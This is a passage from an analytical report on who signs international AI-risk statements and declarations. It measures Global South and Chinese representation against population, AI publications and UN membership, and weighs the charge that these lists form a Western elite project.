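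Even on the longer list, the Paris Call has a lower southern share than any of the earlier declarations. The Paris Call and the September call together give some support to the idea that texts about severe risk have fewer southern signatories. But both began with a small circle of mostly Western leaders, whereas Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley declaration, on the same subject, after the host invited them at the start. The organisers of the Global Call could test the idea by asking the other seven southern governments from Bletchley to endorse the September text, which is still open.

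### What a government's signature is evidence of

Unlike a professor, a government can speak for its country. The eight southern governments at Bletchley represent more than two billion people, most of them in India. If they later broke a promise made there, other governments could hold it against them.

Government signatures do not show that two billion people worry about catastrophic harm from AI. A government may sign because its officials have studied the risk, because it wants good relations with the host, or because signing creates no obligations. A few diplomats may have decided to sign without parliamentary debate. A signature on an open letter is at least one person's own decision, even if the signer only roughly agrees with the text.

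Government signatures and individual signatures often come from different countries. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the October 2024 copy of the 2023 extinction-risk statement lists nobody with an affiliation in any of them. Nepal and Bangladesh had signatories on the statement but were not represented at Bletchley. Someone who saw only the statement might think the warning had never reached Nigeria, while the declaration alone would suggest that the country had accepted it.

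A government's signature can also lapse in practice when the government changes. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden and refused to sign in Paris under President Trump. No list of signatories suggests that American researchers changed their minds between May 2024 and February 2025. A count of governments is better evidence of what states may be willing to negotiate now, while individual signatures are better evidence of whether a country has people who would press for such negotiations under any government.

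A UN vote shows more clearly than a signed declaration which governments refused, because every member state can take part without an invitation from a host. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted on the forty members of a new scientific panel on AI, with 117 states in favour, two against and two abstaining, according to the South Centre. The panel later elected Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio co-chairs. No government has yet had to vote in this way on whether to prohibit a dangerous use of AI.

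## Is it a Western and Chinese elite project? The charge tested

Governments have not voted on prohibiting dangerous uses of AI, so organisers who want to show wide support for limits have to point to their signatories. The charge that the signatories are a Western and Chinese elite therefore challenges much of the organisers' evidence. The charge combines complaints that different people have made about AI companies, AI safety research and international meetings. No prominent critic seems to have made it in those words about a particular list.

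### Who makes the charge

Coding Rights' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* contains some of the sharpest wording. Sixteen women and non-binary people who work on technology and human rights wrote it in May 2023, a week after Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began giving interviews about the dangers of AI. They object that "only wealthy white men get to decide" which dangers count as existential. They argue that the risk is already existential for refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism in border management.

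The letter came out a few weeks before the extinction-risk statement, so it concerns news coverage and government consultations, not a list of signatories. It describes its sixteen authors as people of the global majority, which here includes people of colour in rich countries. At least six work for organisations in the United States, and at least four for organisations in Brazil, Mexico, Myanmar or Pakistan. Their complaint is about race, gender and wealth as much as geography.

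Singh and Vale had made a more geographical argument before the 2023 letters, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They describe the discussion of existential risk as centred on the Global North, and argue that people in the Global South already face dangers of equal moral weight from autonomous weapons, the loss of outsourced work such as call centres, and electronic waste.

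Critics in the West have come closer to attacking the lists themselves. *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, written by human rights advocates for Just Security, calls it ironic that many signatories of the pause letter build the technology and continue to invest in it. It adds that the debate leaves out the people AI will affect most, including migrants, disabled people and the poor. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the extinction-risk statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff was milder, saying that most of the signatories "mean well".

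More recent criticism from the Global South is mostly about who sets the agenda. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, a Pakistani delegate objected to a small group of countries and companies writing the safety standards, and South Africa's delegate wanted frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Chinasa Okolo, introducing a webinar at Brookings (2025), said that accounts of AI safety often put Western perspectives and technical risk first. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, by a practitioner in Ibadan, Nigeria, calls the field "a Western conversation" with very few exceptions.

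The part of the charge about China comes mainly from criticism of companies. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) blames American and Chinese corporations for consolidating "neocolonial structures", and the advocates in Just Security add Western Europe. The Alliance's separate submission, as CADE summarises it, blames only countries and corporations from the Global North. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that all of humanity must shape AI, not a handful of powers, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He was speaking at a conference in Shanghai, so his hosts presumably did not think he was criticising them.

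Together, these complaints amount to four claims:

1. Most of the signatories are Western or Chinese.
2. They belong to an elite.
3. Organisations in rich countries organise, fund and draft the statements.
4. The statements therefore lack legitimacy.

The first three are about facts, and someone could accept all of them and still reject the fourth.

### The representation ratio

A share such as 4% means little without something to compare it with. The representation ratio supplies the comparison:

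Representation ratio = group's share of signatories ÷ group's share of a comparison population

A ratio of 1 means a group is represented proportionally, and a ratio of 0.5 means it has half as many signatories as it would on a proportional list.

The extinction-risk statement has 27 southern signatories out of 689, or 3.9%, while southern countries in the narrow count have roughly 65% of the world's population. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) uses UN projections to put the world total at 8.30 billion in July 2026. Subtracting about 1.35 billion people in developed economies, 1.4 billion in China and fewer than 0.2 billion in Taiwan, Türkiye, Singapore and the Gulf states leaves roughly 5.4 billion. The southern share of signatories is therefore about 0.06 times the southern share of population. A proportional list would have about 450 people from these countries.

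Few of those 5.4 billion people work on AI, so the organisers of an expert statement could reasonably ask for its signatories to be compared with AI researchers. No complete count of AI researchers by country seems to exist. ThePrint (2026) reports that the talent analytics firm Zeki counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Zeki's ranking leaves out China, and ThePrint gives no world total.

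Publications are a workable substitute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) divides computer science papers on AI from 2024 by region. South Asia produced 8.3%, the Middle East and North Africa 4.3%, Latin America and the Caribbean 1.2%, and sub-Saharan Africa 0.8%. Another 37% have no known country. The four regions produced about 23% of the papers whose country is known.

This is a rough estimate of the Global South's share, because the Middle East includes Israel and the Gulf states, and the four regions leave out Indonesia, Vietnam and other developing countries in East Asia. Dropping the Middle East would lower the share to 16%. Adding every East Asian paper from outside China, including those from Japan and South Korea, would raise it to about 37%. The papers with no known country could also change the result if they come disproportionately from smaller universities in poorer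 countries.

The last comparison is with the 193 UN member states, about 133 (69%) of which are in the narrow count. The table gives all three comparisons, using the 292 featured and initial signatories for the Global Call. China's population share comes from Population Review's *World Population* (2026).

| Comparison population | Global South share | Extinction-risk statement | Global Call | China's share | China: extinction-risk statement | China: Global Call |
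|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 65% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 17.5% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| AI papers with a known country, 2024 | 23% (16–37%) | 0.17 (0.11–0.24) | 0.28 (0.18–0.40) | 29% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| UN member states | 69% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.5% | 3.4 | 5.9 |

The ratio for the Global South varies about threefold with the choice of population, but is well below 1 in every row. Even the highest ratio, 0.40 for the Global Call, means that the list has fewer than half the southern signatories it would have if it matched AI publications.

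But the Global South would be overrepresented on the extinction-risk statement if the comparison were limited to highly cited papers. Stanford HAI also lists the ten places with the most papers among the 100 most cited of 2024. Because a paper can count for several places, the ten have 155 credits in total. India, the only one of the ten in the narrow count, has four of these, or 2.6%. This gives the Global South a ratio of about 1.5, which would fall to about 0.8 if other developing countries had four more credits in total.

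An organiser could use this to argue that the list roughly reflects the top of the field. A critic would answer that citations depend partly on the money, computing power and contacts that rich universities have, so the comparison already reflects the inequality it is meant to test. The comparison also fits the lists poorly, because most signatories have not written one of the year's 100 most cited papers, and many, such as the clergy and actors, have never written a paper on AI.

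It seems fairest to measure representation against publications when a statement's organisers wanted to show what experts think, and against population when they speak of risks that are unacceptable to everyone. By both measures, the Global South is heavily underrepresented. India, for example, has slightly more AI authors and inventors than Germany by Zeki's count but only three signatories on the 2023 statement.

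The comparison with member states gives Nauru the same weight as India, so it is of little use for individuals but suits the government declarations better. The southern ratio is 0.41 for the Bletchley Declaration, at least 0.49 for New Delhi, 0.22 for the Nordic leaders' call of September 2026 and at most 0.16 for the Paris Call. Governments in the Global South are therefore underrepresented too, though much less so at the larger summits than southern individuals are on the open letters.

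*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a 2024 UN report's finding that 118 member states, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and that only seven countries took part in all of them. That count predates the New Delhi declaration, which 92 states signed.

### Western, with a few well-placed Chinese names

The phrase "Western and Chinese" overstates China's share of the signatories by suggesting two groups of similar importance. Chinese signatories make up 1.7% of the extinction-risk list, fewer than those from the rest of the Global South, and 3.1% of the 292 people on the Global Call.

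China is even more underrepresented than the Global South when the comparison is with AI papers. Its ratio on the extinction-risk statement is 0.06, against 0.17 for the narrow count. The gap would probably be larger for leading research. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts 12,046 authorships from China at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and 9,058 from the United States. A list that reflected the conference would have more signatories from China than from the United States. China's ratios in the last row of the table are high only because it is one state among 193.

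The charge is stronger when only the most prominent signatories are counted. Chinese signatories hold five of the first fifty places on the extinction-risk statement, or 10%, about six times their share of the whole list. The Global South has at most one, depending on which copy of the statement is used. A journalist who looked only at the top of the page could fairly see it as a Western list with a Chinese contingent.

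The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the opposite impression, because a former Colombian president and a Filipino journalist appear well before the first Chinese scientist. Of the eight signatories the organisers quote at the top of the page, only Maria Ressa counts as Global South, and only Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance counts as Chinese.

The description "Western and Chinese elite project" fits only one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese scientists help convene the meetings and make up between a fifth and a half of the signatories. For the other lists, "Western, with a few senior Chinese scientists" would be more accurate. The difference matters politically because a government might treat a project led jointly by the United States and China as the start of an agreement between them. A Western list with a dozen Chinese names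 is much weaker evidence that such an agreement is possible.

### What kind of elite

Almost any statement by experts comes from an elite, if the word means people with education, position and public standing. The organisers of the Global Call openly look for people of some standing, so they would probably accept this part of the charge. The southern signatories are also elite in this sense, since those on the 2023 list are mostly professors and those on the Global Call are mostly officials or heads of organisations.

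The critics would have trouble passing the same test, because by occupation they also belong to a small, highly educated group. Twelve of the sixteen people who signed the Coding Rights letter lead or founded an organisation, and another is a professor. They do not have the wealth or access of a technology executive, and the letter says some have gone into exile for their work. But the communities they want policymakers to consult did not sign the letter.

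"Elite" is more useful in a narrower sense, meaning people who profit from AI or decide how companies build it. About a fifth of the signatories of the extinction-risk statement worked for AI developers. On the Global Call, at least 44 of the 292 featured and initial signatories (15%) work for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Their employers are a poor guide to their views, since they include both Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kate Crawford of Microsoft's research arm, who is best known as a critic of the industry.

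These shares are large enough to justify questions about motive, especially with chief executives at the top of the 2023 list, but too small to show that either statement is an industry project. The Global Call also asks for binding rules with outside verification, which companies have an obvious reason to resist. Baker's accusation of self-serving hype applies more easily to the 2023 statement, a single sentence that commits its signatories to nothing.

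### Who organises and who pays

The third claim is largely true of organisation and drafting. The organisers of the extinction-risk statement, the Global Call and the open petitions work mainly from the United States and Europe. Norway and Finland started the leaders' call of September 2026. Chinese institutions have hosted meetings of the dialogues, and Chinese scientists help write the dialogues' statements. The southern coalitions' texts of 2026 are the clear exceptions.

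The newest list of signatories from the Global Call's organisers shows little sign of change. Four days after its launch, 22 organisations had signed the statement on recursive self-improvement from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. Only one of them (about 5%), a Brazilian centre that studies AI governance, is identifiably from the Global South, compared with 16% of the organisations on the Global Call. None of the 16 southern organisations that signed the Global Call a year earlier was on the new list. The organisers were still collecting signatures, but the early names suggest that they again began with groups they already worked with.

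Less is public about funding. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with five staff members among the signatories of the extinction-risk statement, has disclosed grants of several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety. The best-known donation to the Future of Life Institute came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and was worth several hundred million dollars. The front page of the Global Call lists the organisations that manage the campaign but no funders.

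These gifts show that northern money supports the organisers, but not that a donor chose the wording or signatories of any statement. Northern foundations also fund digital rights groups in the Global South, such as Paradigm Initiative, which received a grant from the Mott Foundation. Disqualifying every text with northern funding behind it would therefore also exclude many of the critics.

Money probably matters more through its effect on who can take part. EUIdeas' *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* (2024) argues that northern scholars can set research agendas and policy recommendations because they have better funding and academic networks. The practitioner in Ibadan estimates that the people working on AI safety in Africa "can be counted on two hands", and says most of them have other jobs. An organiser who recruits through the field's existing network will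 find few Africans, even without meaning to exclude anyone.

### Absence is not disagreement

Some evidence from Nigeria suggests that the low share of southern signatories is partly due to lack of contact with the warnings rather than rejection of them. The Ibadan practitioner helps to run courses there that introduce researchers and officials to alignment and catastrophic risk. Most participants have never come across these ideas before, and their usual response is "why has nobody brought this to us?" People who join such a course are already curious, so their response is weak evidence about Nigerians in general.

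Several African writers also argue for more engagement with the most capable systems. Abungu makes this case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for a Canadian think tank. He is a doctoral student at Cambridge, so the counting rule would place him in the United Kingdom. A count by affiliation can therefore miss African participation. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) argues that African governments should not treat AI safety as a concession to other people's priorities. If they stay out, they could depend on foreign governance as well as foreign technology.

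In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans and more than 28,000 adults in 24 other countries, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults in Brazil, the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, compared with only 16% in South Korea, so concern does not divide neatly between rich and poor countries.

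In Pew's survey, around half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. The opinions of people who have barely heard of AI may not be very stable.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG found more optimism about AI in poorer countries. They surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Roughly three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. But the researchers counted China and some Gulf states as emerging economies, and they used online panels, which tend to miss poorer and rural people.

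Neither survey asked about extinction or international red lines. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI would count as concerned in Pew's figures, and someone who trusts a translation app might still want a ban on autonomous weapons. Organisers therefore cannot use the results to claim that the Global South's public supports their statements. The results also do not support the criticism that concern about AI is a preoccupation of rich countries, since Brazil is among the most worried countries Pew surveyed.

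### Whether legitimacy depends on who signs

The last claim is that a statement deserves less weight because of the makeup of its signatories. How far this is right depends on the statement's purpose.

The extinction-risk statement is mainly a warning, and whether a warning is true does not depend on where its signatories live. Hinton and Bengio could be right about the danger even if every other signatory came from California. Similarly, if a volcanologist in Iceland says that a mountain in Indonesia is about to erupt, the people living below it should ask about the evidence rather than complain that too few Indonesians signed the report.

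Geography still somewhat affects how convincing the list is. The organisers published hundreds of names so that readers would take the number and standing of the signatories as evidence. Such evidence is stronger when people reach the same conclusion independently. Fifteen signatories from the University of Toronto may have influenced one another or responded to the same respected colleague. Fifteen researchers spread across Toronto, Nairobi, São Paulo and Dhaka would be less likely to share all the same assumptions, so their agreement would be stronger evidence.

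The volcano comparison also holds only if everyone agrees on which risks to watch. Orembo grants that deception, biological attacks and loss of control are legitimate concerns, but separates these "model risks" from "deployment risks", which depend on the institutions and people around a system. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause harm where courts are weak or nobody has tested it in the local language. Orembo cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Researchers who work in the local language are better placed to find such errors than those at a laboratory in San Francisco.

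This is an argument from expertise for including more people from the Global South. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) makes the argument more broadly, saying that governance without African perspectives can miss safety and security problems the continent faces. The view that warnings rest on expertise therefore does not settle the dispute in the organisers' favour. It supports the organisers when they warn of a specific danger, but an organiser who calls something the most important risk is also judging priorities, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

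The Global Call and the Beijing red lines raise a further problem, because their signatories want governments to adopt rules. People who have to live under a rule have a claim to help make it, however good the experts' reasons are. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) says that discussions of AI governance will be legitimate "only if" the Global South can participate substantively and with an equal voice.

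The South Centre says AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for developing countries. Its priorities include control over national data, infrastructure funding through a proposed Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer and support for open-source models. It also wants developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. None of the seven priorities is a prohibition, and some could conflict with one. For example, a rule against openly releasing the most dangerous models would limit the open-source development the South Centre wants to encourage.

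*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for participation may be practical, because a regime that leaves countries out may fail, as it could with climate change, pandemics or terrorism. A developer facing a ban in Europe could move to a country that had never agreed to it. This argument is weaker for frontier training runs, which require enormous computing power and are possible in few places, than for surveillance tools and models that anyone can download.

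Hendrycks replied in 2023 that warning about extinction does not mean ignoring present harms. This answers the complaint about priorities but not the one about who sets them. The Global Call's organisers say that the definition of each red line must come from talks between scientists and diplomats, and they proposed using the UN dialogue for a global consultation. On this view, the call is only a request to begin negotiations, so its signatories do not need to represent everyone who would take part.

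That answer is good but incomplete. A self-selected list could not authorise a treaty even if 65% of its names came from the Global South, because nobody elected the signatories. But the organisers also suggest that a "coalition of the willing", possibly drawn from countries in the G7's process on AI, could start the work and then take the idea to the G7, the G20 and BRICS. Such a coalition might well write the first draft, and countries that join later usually find it easier to adjust a draft than to replace it. The organisers' best precedent for this is the Mine Ban Treaty, which middle powers and civil society achieved without the largest military powers.

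Another reply is that there is not enough time. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes calls for capacity-building but says the urgency requires practical solutions. If dangerous systems are a year or two away, waiting for every government to build up expertise could take too long. Urgency is a weaker excuse for the makeup of the signatory lists, since inviting a coalition in Nairobi takes no longer than inviting a professor in Milan.

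Some of the people critics say are missing would support red lines of their own. The African Observatory on Responsible AI told the UN that Africa faces severe risks of exclusion from the design and governance of AI, and asked for clear commitments to red lines grounded in human rights. Its submission drew on a consultation that included several staff of the Global Center on AI Governance, whose chief executive, Rachel Adams, is a featured signatory of the Global Call.

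The observatory also proposes remedies that could be adapted to open letters. It wants meetings in African cities, and travel funding for people from poorer regions because self-funded participation favours well-established organisations. It also asks the UN to publish whose contributions changed the final decisions. The organisers of a future statement could do the same with comments on their drafts, at almost no cost, so that readers could see whether southern signatories had helped write the text or only signed it.
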